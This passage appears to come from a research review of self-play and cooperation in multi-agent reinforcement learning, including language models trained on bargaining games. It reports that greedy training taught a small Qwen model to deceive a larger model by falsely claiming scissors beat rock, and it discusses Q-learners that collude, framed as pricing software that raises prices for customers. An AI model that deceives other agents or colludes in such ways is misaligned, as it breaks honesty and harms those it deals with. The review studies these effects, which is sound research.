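| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | γ < 1/2 |

The second row follows from comparing 5 + 0γ with 3 + 3γ. When γ is at least 2/3, no plan does better than cooperating, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. This assumes they don't know which round is last. If they did, both would defect in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

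Always defecting is also an equilibrium for any γ, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with an unconditional defector. Repetition therefore allows cooperation but does not make it likely. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) calls the cooperative equilibria notoriously hard to reach by self-interested reward maximisation.

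### Why learning still drifts to defection

A learner doesn't choose among equilibria. It responds to how its partner behaves now, and in self-play that partner is a copy of the current policy. Suppose the partner reacts only to the player's last move, and let r be its reciprocity, meaning how much more likely it is to cooperate after a cooperative move than after a defection. Defecting once against a cooperating partner gains 2 immediately. If the player cooperates again in the next round, the partner's reaction costs it 3γr on average. So defecting pays whenever

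r < 2 / (3γ)

For tit-for-tat, r is 1, and the condition again requires γ to be at least 2/3. With γ = 0.9, r has to be at least 0.74 to deter defection. A friendly policy that cooperates 95% of the time after cooperation and 65% of the time after a defection has an r of 0.3. Defecting against it gains 2 and loses 0.81, so the pooled update makes both copies defect more.

The update also makes the copies less forgiving, which raises r. Cooperation can therefore recover if they stop forgiving defections before they stop rewarding cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied these dynamics in a simplified dilemma where a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. Over a long game, cooperating more raises a player's own payoff only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. They simulated 2,500 learners with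 random initial strategies and c/b = ½, each following the gradient of its own reward against the whole population.

The learners ended up always defecting when they all had the same learning rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat when their rates varied. This strategy almost always rewards cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness collapsed in both populations, but some slow learners in the mixed population were still highly reciprocal at that point. With them present, the others earned more by cooperating than by defecting, and then became more reciprocal too.

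Every copy of a shared policy changes at once, so there are no slow learners to preserve reciprocity. Random noise in the updates might not help either. Wolfe and Plotkin found that a little noise led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, studied a case closer to self-play with one policy. Their model comes from evolutionary biology, but like the pooled update, it follows the gradient of a player's own payoff where both players use the same strategy. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers checked 6,561 evenly spaced strategies in a mild dilemma, with the cost of cooperation set at a tenth of its benefit. All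 four probabilities were falling at 3,269 of these points and rising at 1,424. These initial directions favor defection, though they don't show where each strategy would end up.

LaPorte and colleagues also show that established cooperation can become vulnerable to defection. If both copies always cooperate after mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation eventually becomes the only outcome, and the gradient for their responses to the other three outcomes is exactly zero. Training then no longer maintains the punishment that deterred defection. In a neural network, noise or updates for other situations could weaken that punishment without visibly changing play, until an occasional defection earns more than cooperation.

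### Language models that start out cooperative

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have cooperative habits that a small, randomly initialised network lacks. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether such habits survive self-play. They used three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs used here. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, so that the model can't simply recall what it has read about it.
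- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both know all the values, and the values differ for at least one kind. Both submit claims at the same time. If the claims add up to more than there is, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins after exchanging one message each. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning card and 1 to the other, so they need to tell each other the truth to know who should get the coins.

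In the last two games, the players earn the most in total when each item goes to whoever values it more, but either player gains in the current round by claiming everything.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, each against itself. Their method, multi-agent GRPO, is a policy gradient without a critic. The program plays a group of K games with the same random cards or item values, and computes the advantage in game k from a seat's discounted returns G:

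Aₖ = Gₖ − (average G of the other K − 1 games)

Each seat's advantage depends only on its own rewards, so this is the own-reward gradient again.

In the dilemma, every model's average reward started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models cooperated for a while before turning greedy, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. By the end, the models claimed as much as possible of every item in Split No-Comm, even items they valued less than the other player did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their cards but still claimed all the coins.

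The result held across all three games and model families, which makes it much stronger evidence than DipNet's single run. A cooperative habit might still survive training that protected it more, since the penalty for departing from the original model was zero in the dilemma and small in the other two games. The fixed number of rounds probably doesn't explain the result, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the length random.

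Greedy training also taught a model to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the larger one's expense. In some games it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up the coins.

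### Shared rewards produce easy victims

An obvious alternative is the team gradient, which trains on the sum of both players' rewards. Piche and colleagues trained another set of models this way, and in Trust-and-Split these models earned an average of 49.9 each per round when paired with each other. The maximum average is 50, reached when the player with the winning card takes all ten coins, worth 100, since each player holds that card half the time. Two greedy models take five coins each and average 27.5.

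Against greedy models, however, the summed-reward models earned only 17.5, while their opponents earned 50.6. The summed-reward models would have earned more by being greedy too. During training they had met only partners that also maximised the total, so they never had a reason to learn to punish. A high self-play score therefore shows that a model cooperates with copies of itself, but not that the cooperation would last against a selfish player.

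### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, propose an update meant to produce players who cooperate but can't be exploited. It belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which a learner takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other player does. For player 1, the method replaces the usual advantage with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

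A¹ₜ is player 1's advantage at step t, and A²ₜ is player 2's. The bracketed term is the sum of player 1's earlier advantages in the same game, with recent ones counting more, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the game has gone well for player 1, the sum is positive and the update favours actions that help player 2. The update favours actions that hurt player 2 if the game has gone badly for player 1, because the sum is then negative.

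For example, suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and a cooperative move has an advantage of −0.4 for the player who makes it and +1.5 for the other. If the player's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 1.5 ≈ +1.2. The total is +0.8, so the update makes cooperating more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −1.6 and the update makes cooperating less likely. Over many games, the policy learns something like tit-for-tat.

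Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the other player tries to maximise its own return and is exponentially more likely to choose actions with higher expected returns. Player 1 can then encourage a move by raising the other player's return after it. If the other player's move at step k came with a good result for player 1, player 1 should later act to raise the other's return, and otherwise to lower it. The term does this for every pair of steps by multiplying earlier values of A¹ by the current A².

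Summing the rewards adds A²ₜ to the advantage in every round, however the other player has behaved. Advantage Alignment first multiplies A²ₜ by a number that can be negative, so it can discourage actions that help the other player as well as encourage them. Training needs both players' advantages, which self-play already provides, but the finished policy needs only its own observations.

Duque and colleagues obtained a policy close to tit-for-tat with small networks in the repeated dilemma. Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B and also had the model play half its games against earlier checkpoints. The table shows average rewards per round, with the first-named player's reward before the slash. The cooperators are hand-written programs in Split No-Comm and models trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split. The score for two cooperators in Split No-Comm follows from the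 game's rules.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator against defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment against defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

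The models gave up some of the gains from full cooperation and in return lost very little to defectors. They also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish model against a frozen Advantage Alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward.

Opponent shaping can lead to unfair outcomes. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found with a different shaping method that language-model agents could steer learning opponents towards mutual benefit in some games and exploit them in others.

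### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained three models for each variant. These are the average rewards in self-play:

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier checkpoints as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
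| Without the alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the alignment term, the models became greedy in all three games, even though they still played against earlier checkpoints. Training against earlier checkpoints can keep a policy from forgetting, but the policy gains nothing by cooperating with checkpoints that seldom punish defection.

Removing the checkpoints mattered only in Split No-Comm, where all three runs ended close to greedy play. This is probably not chance, because if each run had the same one-in-four risk of turning greedy as under the full method, all three would do so less than 2% of the time. It is unclear why the checkpoints matter in that game but not in the other two.

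The one-in-four risk comes from the main experiment, where 2 of 8 runs in each bargaining game ended with the score that constant defection would earn. Piche and colleagues attribute the poor runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those it used in training, which corrupted the updates and degraded the model's language. Duque and colleagues also prove that the method's extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so the method does not help the model leave mutual defection.

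The strength β also needs careful tuning. The models turn greedy if it is too small, and if it is too large, they can make the product of advantages positive by doing badly themselves. Piche and colleagues used 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three games. They also tried the Qwen settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, in Trust-and-Split. In all three runs, its output became increasingly random after about 400 steps and then malformed. Separate tuning might have prevented this, but so far the method has worked with only one family of language models.

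### Negotiation where greed leaves both with nothing

Self-play on individual reward doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, another game about dividing hats, books and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the players exchange messages before submitting private proposals.

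In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself. The program kept the record of each player that scored above average and fine-tuned the model on those records. After ten rounds, the share of games that ended in agreement had risen from 6.8% to 96.4%, and the average score from 0.4 to 5.8 out of a possible 7.5. When the model played with people, the agreement rate also rose, from 13.3% to 76.5%.

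The rules are part of the explanation. In Deal or No Deal, both players get nothing if their proposals don't fit together, so reaching an agreement is in each player's own interest and the own-reward gradient favours it. In Split No-Comm, by contrast, two players who claim everything still get half each.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and finish games, not to negotiate better. Before training, it often invented items or submitted proposals that contradicted its messages. The share of messages that GPT-4 labelled as containing such errors or false statements fell from 27% to 6%. Among games with people that ended in agreement, scores did not improve with further training. Self-play also added much less when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 300 human games. The score with people then rose from 4.8 to 5.7 in two rounds and slipped to 5.5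 in the third.

The study is good evidence that self-play can teach a model the basic skills that cooperation requires. It doesn't contradict the findings of Piche and colleagues, whose models already knew how to play and could gain by being greedy.

### Partners whose strategy is unknown

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got selfish learners to cooperate by changing which partners they played against. The learners were small, separately trained networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and received the whole history of the game as input. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with random probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The input did not reveal which kind of partner a learner faced.

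The learners ended up cooperating with each other, whether they trained with A2C, the algorithm used for DipNet, or with a method that plans using a learned model of the game. They went back to mutual defection when the researchers removed the random strategies or told the learners who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, which they tested separately:

1. Against varied partners, a learner does best by working out the partner's strategy from its moves and adapting within the game.
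2. Another learner can exploit this. By cooperating just often enough, it can make cooperation the adaptive player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward. Game theorists call this extortion.
3. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and the updates reinforce the result.

If the learner knows that its partner is another learner, it doesn't need to adapt during the game. Its partner then has no adaptation to exploit through extortion, so the second step fails.

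The third step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortionists at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. The experiments also used only one game and small networks. Language models already adapt to their partner within a conversation, so varied partners might have a similar effect on them, but Weis and colleagues didn't test this.

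### Copies that switch together

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that self-play alone can lead from constant defection to cooperation. They are concerned with pricing software, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers. The learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Both players share one table of estimates and remember only the last round.

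The proof starts with two copies that always defect and with estimates for cooperating that are set optimistically high:

1. The copies defect again and again, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true, low value.
2. It drops below the estimate for cooperating, which hasn't changed because neither copy has tried it. Both copies switch to cooperating in the same round and earn the reward for mutual cooperation.
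3. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate for a while. The estimate for that defection falls too, until they cooperate there as well.

The result is a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The copies reach it because they face the same situation, use the same table and choose without randomness, so they always switch together. The learner therefore never experiences cooperating alone, which would have discouraged cooperation. A policy-gradient learner, by contrast, samples each copy's move separately, so it often encounters rounds where one copy defects while the other cooperates.

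The proof allows a small amount of random exploration if the learning steps are also small. In the experiments, cooperation disappeared when each copy explored in 20% of its moves. A small neural network trained by Q-learning also learned the Pavlov strategy, after first training against a random opponent. Bertrand and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work.

The dilemma must also be mild enough for Pavlov to deter defection. The discount factor γ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P is the payoff for mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, this ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so Pavlov can't deter defection at any discount factor below 1.

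### Cooperation with similar partners

A policy can also reciprocate without repeated rounds if it can tell how similar its partner is. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a one-shot dilemma in which each policy receives a noisy number that measures how much the two policies differ. The simplest policy that uses this number cooperates if it is below a threshold. Suppose both players have a threshold of 1, and the number is the difference between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Both then always cooperate.

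If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time. The policies now differ by 0.1, so the other player defects 10% of the time. In the paper's example, a defection earns the defector 1 and takes 3 from the other player's payoff, so the player who lowered its threshold gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other player's. With the payoffs used here, where exploiting a cooperator earns 5, the same change would be slightly profitable, so this kind of cooperation also depends on how strong the temptation to defect is.

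Learning such a policy from scratch is hard. Oesterheld and colleagues trained two networks in turn against each other on a more complex dilemma, in which each move is a mathematical function. Without pre-training, all 26 runs ended in defection or very close to it. The researchers then pre-trained each network on the sum of two scores, one against an exact copy of itself and one against a randomly generated policy. This taught it to cooperate at low differences and defect at high ones. With pre-training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, where −1 means full cooperation and −5 full defection.

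Differentiating a policy's score against an exact copy of itself gives the team gradient, because both copies change together. Once the networks trained on their own rewards, they quickly lost some of their initial cooperation, but most runs kept a substantial part of it. An ordinary pooled update might keep less, because it treats the observed difference as a fixed input and so leaves out how changing one player's policy would make the other defect more.

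### What separates the cases

Reciprocity matters most, because a selfish learner in a dilemma benefits from cooperating only if defection brings a penalty. Piche and colleagues' language models started out cooperative but became greedy, whereas most of those trained with Advantage Alignment learned to punish defection and kept cooperating. Third parties can also punish defection. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained with PPO defected even though cooperating lowered their own reward by only 0.1 and raised their partner's by 0.5, while agents that learned to track reputations cooperated.

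The starting policy affects whether reciprocity has time to develop. The clearest evidence comes from Oesterheld and colleagues, whose two sets of runs differed only in pre-training but had almost opposite outcomes. A policy that merely cooperates often is a poor starting point because it rewards defection. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, the outcome depended on how much reciprocity remained after forgiveness had collapsed.

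Varied partners help cooperation if adapting to some of them is worthwhile. This was true of the random strategies that Weis and colleagues used, but not of Piche and colleagues' old checkpoints when the models trained only on their own rewards. However, the two studies used very different networks, and nobody has yet trained language models against random strategies in the same games.

Training on summed rewards removes the dilemma between copies, but leaves them defenceless against other players. The rules of Deal or No Deal also remove it, because both sides do worse if they fail to agree. Comparisons between the studies are less reliable than comparisons within them, because Liao and colleagues also started from a weaker model than Piche and colleagues and used a different training method. DipNet was trained on each seat's own reward and played only with copies of itself, and cooperation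 usually decayed under those conditions in these smaller games.

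## Exploration and the blurring of cooperation in a shared network

Besides individual reward, the shared network itself may be a reason why copies of a policy stop cooperating. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) argue that random exploration by hundreds of agents feeds the network conflicting data until it barely distinguishes the value of cooperating from the value of defecting. Their experiments are good evidence that exploration during training reduces cooperation in this setting, but much weaker evidence that the shared network is the cause.

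### One network, one memory

Weng and Lee use Q-learning, as Bertrand and colleagues did. After each move, the algorithm corrects Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward for taking action a after observing s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next observation, α is the step size, and the maximum is the highest estimate among the actions available next. A table stores every estimate separately, but a neural network computes them all from the same weights, so correcting one estimate can shift others, a side effect called interference.

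Deep Q-learning usually trains on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past moves. When agents share a network, all their moves go into the same buffer. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that stored moves become outdated because they reflect how the other agents behaved at the time. They added the exploration rate and the training iteration to each observation so that the network could distinguish old data from new. In small StarCraft battles, this greatly improved networks without memory. It helped networks with memory less, since they could already partly infer the stage of training from how randomly the units moved. All the units shared one reward, so outdated data can cause problems even when no agent gains by defecting.

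Exploration means sometimes trying actions that don't currently look best. Weng and Lee use softmax exploration, which chooses action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. If one of two actions leads by 0.5, the agent picks it 99% of the time at τ = 0.1 but only 62% of the time at τ = 1.

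### Nine hundred agents on a grid

Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose opposite edges join up. At every step, each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours, using the same move against all of them, and receives the average payoff:

| | The neighbour cooperates | The neighbour defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | −d |
| Defect | 1 + d | 0 |

The harshness d ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. Each agent observed only its own last move and those of its neighbours, so there were 32 possible observations. All agents shared one network, with a single hidden layer of 96 units, which estimated the value of each of the two actions.

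Training lasted 95,000 steps, during which the temperature fell steadily. Weng and Lee measured exploration by the average temperature over the first half of training. After training, they stopped all learning, set the temperature to 0.1 and recorded how often the agents cooperated over 5,000 steps. Each result is an average over 30 random seeds.

Cooperation fell as either exploration or harshness rose, and it fell furthest when both were high. At d = 0.25, more exploration also shrank the average gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting toward zero. The estimates stayed bounded, so training did not diverge. The decline in cooperation also appeared on grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with other network sizes, buffer sizes, discount factors, loss functions and optimisers.

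Limited network capacity is unlikely to explain the drop in cooperation at high exploration, although Weng and Lee conclude that a single network of fixed capacity can't accommodate conflicting signals from so many agents. A hidden layer of 96 units can represent any values for 32 observations exactly. Agents with larger networks cooperated more at low exploration, but their cooperation fell to similarly low levels at high exploration.

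Stale data is also an unlikely cause. If each of the buffer's 90,000 entries is one agent's move, the buffer holds only the last 100 steps, during which the temperature barely changes. Larger buffers, which keep older data, led to more cooperation at low exploration.

### What incentives alone would predict

Defecting earns exactly d more than cooperating, whatever the neighbours do, so cooperation pays only if they reciprocate. Exploration weakens reciprocity. Suppose an agent values cooperating 0.5 above defecting after its partner cooperates, and 0.5 below after its partner defects:

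| Temperature | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Reciprocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by d and raises its partner's by 1 + d. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for long two-player games, reciprocity must exceed d/(1 + d) for cooperation to benefit the agent. This threshold is 0.09 at d = 0.10, 0.20 at d = 0.25 and 0.29 at d = 0.40. At a temperature of 1, cooperating would therefore benefit the agent in the two milder games but not in the harshest. The real threshold on the grid is probably higher, because each neighbour also reacts to three other agents. If incentives alone determined behaviour, cooperation would fall as exploration or harshness increased, and would be lowest where both were high.

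They can also explain why cooperation stays low after the temperature falls, since mutual defection is an equilibrium at any temperature.

The size of the value gap could help to separate the two explanations. If the neighbours ignore an agent's moves, the value of defecting should exceed that of cooperating by exactly d, which was 0.25 in the runs where Weng and Lee measured the gap. A gap that levels off near 0.25 would mean that the network had correctly learned the advantage of defecting, while a much smaller gap would suggest that it had blurred a real difference. At the evaluation temperature of 0.1, agents would cooperate about 8% of the time with a gap of 0.25 and half the time with a gap of zero.

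Blurring of this kind is plausible. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, endless mutual cooperation is worth 100, so estimation errors could easily hide a difference of 0.25. But the blurring would push cooperation towards 50% rather than zero.

Weng and Lee also report a "greedy" evaluation, in which agents should always pick the action with the higher estimate. They say they set the temperature to 1 for this test, but under their formula that makes the choices more random than in the main evaluation. The test therefore can't show which action the network preferred.

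### Separate networks and extra signals

To test whether sharing a network was the cause, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they found the harshest payoffs at which cooperation stayed above a cutoff. With one network, this limit fell steadily as exploration increased, but with ten, it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

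The comparison favours separate networks much less than it seems to. The cutoff was 55% cooperation for the single network but only 15% for the ten separate networks, because the ten-network version cooperated far less overall. A population that already cooperates little has less cooperation to lose, so a flatter trend doesn't show that splitting the network preserved cooperation, although Weng and Lee argue that only the trends matter.

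Splitting the network into ten also meant that only about one neighbour in ten used the same network, so most neighbours no longer changed together. This could matter because the two Q-learners in Bertrand and colleagues' proof reached cooperation by switching at the same time. Sharing may have helped the 900 agents to cooperate in the first place. Each of the ten networks also received data from only a tenth as many agents.

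The other intervention gave the shared network the kind of extra information that Foerster and colleagues had used:

| Added to the observation | Effect compared with the original network |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature | Modest gain at low and medium exploration, worse at high exploration |
| Training progress | Large gain in a narrow middle range, then a sharp decline |
| Both | Cooperation stayed stable and rose slightly with exploration |

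Weng and Lee take this as causal evidence that the network failed because it couldn't observe the stage of training. The success of the joint signal does show that what the network observes matters, but their explanation doesn't easily account for why both signals were necessary. The temperature fell linearly throughout each run, so its value alone indicated how far training had progressed. If missing information were the whole problem, adding the temperature should have been enough. The second signal may instead have made the estimates easier to learn.

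The improvement is also compatible with the incentive explanation. A network that observes the stage of training can learn separate values for the end of the run, when its neighbours act less randomly and can reciprocate more reliably. Cooperation may then yield more reward than defection, even if it did not earlier.

A random network in which every agent had four neighbours produced nearly the same curve as the grid, as did a network divided into modules, although the study's introduction says that random connections between agents eliminate the benefit of the grid. Only the small-world network, which mixes local and long-range links, had low cooperation at every level of exploration. Weng and Lee attribute this to the long-range links, but the random network also has many of them. One possible reason is that small-world networks often give agents different numbers of neighbours, while the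 observation has room for exactly four.

### Exploration without a shared network

Exploration can destroy cooperation without any blurring in a network. Bertrand and colleagues found that heavy exploration ended cooperation even with a shared table, which has no interference between observations. They also note that if the copies choose both moves equally often in every situation, the only stable set of estimates favours defecting everywhere.

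Defection can also prevail with very little exploration. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) placed 2,500 agents on a grid, each with its own table. The agents explored in 1% of their moves, and the payoffs matched Weng and Lee's mildest game. Cooperation peaked when each agent had about three neighbours, but was modest even then, and the average agent valued defecting more highly in every situation. The comparison with Weng and Lee is rough because the agents observed only how many neighbours had cooperated. Still, the result fits the suspicion that separate learners cooperate less than copies sharing one network.

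Other studies found that exploration can increase cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analysed separate learners in a dilemma where their actions also change the environment. A moderate bonus for random play weakened strong preferences for defection, which helped preserve a prosperous environment. If the learners cared enough about the future, every starting point could then lead to cooperation. In the ordinary dilemma, *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports that cutting random moves from 10% to 0.001% lowered cooperation for many payoffs among Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds. Whether exploration raises or lowers cooperation therefore depends on the game, what the agents remember and how they learn, so the decline that Weng and Lee found does not hold in general.

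### When sharing weights causes interference

There is better evidence of interference in tasks that require agents to behave differently. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared two games with a common reward, one for choosing different actions and one for choosing the same action. The agents could see everyone's earlier moves. Average rewards over ten seeds, out of a maximum of 1, were:

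| Game and number of agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identity labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different actions, 2 agents | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions, 16 agents | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action, 2 agents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action, 16 agents | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Even with identity labels, the shared network had difficulty learning different behaviour for each agent. Tessera and colleagues compared the agents' gradients and found that they often pointed in opposing directions, so an update that helped one agent hindered another. The conflict nearly vanished when the network received only the labels, without observations. Their solution is a second network that generates separate weights for each agent from its label.

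These results give little support to Weng and Lee's explanation. Full cooperation on the grid requires everyone to make the same move, and sharing a network was a large advantage in the game that rewarded identical moves. However, the grid also adds a temptation to defect, which neither of Tessera and colleagues' games has.

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a shared Q-network with identity labels to steer agents to a common goal on a grid. Over 50 seeds, the agents usually coordinated on small, sparsely populated grids, but success fell towards zero as the grids became larger or more crowded. Without the labels, prediction errors stayed steady, but the agents no longer coordinated at all. Weng and Lee's network also had no labels, and it too learned stably but ended with poor cooperation, so stable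 training does not show that agents have learned to work together.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained teams of language models in which some roles write solutions and another makes the final decision. All roles receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Teams with one shared policy learned more slowly than teams with a separate policy for each role in nearly every comparison, but the slowdown turned out to have a simpler cause than sharing itself.

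The training averaged the loss over the words of each output, so each word of a short verdict counted for more than each word of a long solution. On mathematics problems, the deciding role therefore supplied most of the shared gradient. When Zeng and colleagues corrected this weighting in one such team, the shared policy learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak, then declined as they had. They trained each configuration only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the correction shows that a shared network can learn slowly for reasons other than a lack of capacity for several roles.

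Smaller findings also suggest that how much sharing a policy harms performance depends on the task. In *CocoRNA* (2026), agents that designed different parts of an RNA molecule did slightly worse with a shared policy over six runs. *PRIME* (2026) reports that different units of a shared network are inactive depending on which agent's observation it is processing. Agents can thus use partly different sets of units, though this alone doesn't show that they interfere with one another.

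### Experiments that could separate the causes

The simplest decisive experiment would replace Weng and Lee's network with a shared table, which would need only 64 entries for 32 observations and two actions. The payoffs, grid, replay buffer, temperature schedule and number of updates should stay the same. If cooperation still fell as exploration increased, interference between observations could not be the main cause. If cooperation persisted, the network would probably be the cause.

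Researchers could also measure directly whether the network's estimates are wrong. They would freeze a trained network in all 900 agents, make one agent cooperate or defect after a given observation, and let play continue normally. Comparing that agent's average later rewards after each move, over many repetitions, would give the true difference between the two moves. If defecting earned more, the network would have learned its incentives correctly. If cooperating earned more but the network valued the two moves equally, it would have blurred them.

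## Conventions that only the copies understand, and how human data holds them in place

A policy can become hard for outsiders to work with even when nobody gains by defecting. If players share a goal but can reach it in several equally good ways, they need a shared convention. Copies of a single policy always follow the same convention because they have the same weights, but a person or a policy from another training run may follow a different one.

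### The lever game

Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its value, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Suppose an untrained policy chooses every lever with probability 0.1. Against a copy of itself, choosing any of the nine levers earns 0.1 on average, and choosing the tenth earns 0.09. If noise in the updates raises the probability of one of the nine to 0.12, choosing that lever earns 0.12 and choosing any other earns slightly less than before. Later updates keep raising its probability until the copies always choose it and score 1. Both players receive the same reward, so selfishness plays no part in this.

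A second run with a different random seed also ends on one of the nine levers, but not necessarily the same one, because the nine are interchangeable. Policies from two runs match about one time in nine, so their average cross-play score is about 0.11, although each scores 1 with a copy of itself. They would have earned 0.9 if both had learned to choose the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can single out from the rules.

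Other-Play, a training method from 2020, is designed to find such choices. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways to reorder the nine equal levers. During training, the program gives each player its own randomly drawn relabelling, so the copies can't rely on a lever's label. If the policy chooses the tenth lever with probability q, its average score is

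0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

The second term covers games in which both players choose one of the nine levers. They match in one in nine of these games, whatever convention the policy has. The score is 0.11 at q = 0 and 0.9 at q = 1, so the best policy always chooses the tenth lever.

Gradient steps don't always reach this policy. The expected reward is 0.9q for the tenth lever and (1 − q)/9 for each of the others, so the update raises q only if q is already above about 0.11. From an equal mix, where q is 0.1, exact gradient steps would slowly move q towards zero. In a game this small, a few restarts from different initial policies solve the problem.

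A more serious limitation is that the designer has to know the symmetries in advance. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) add in *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* that even when the designer knows them, a game can have several policies that are all optimal for Other-Play but don't work together.

### Compatible policies through more randomness

Forkel and colleagues avoid the need for a list of symmetries by greatly increasing the entropy bonus, the reward for random play. They prove that in cooperative games, policy-gradient training with a large enough finite bonus converges to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable actions alike. Without the bonus, training can end at any of several equally good conventions. A large enough bonus leaves only one endpoint because entropy has a single maximum, where all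 actions are equally likely. The proof covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

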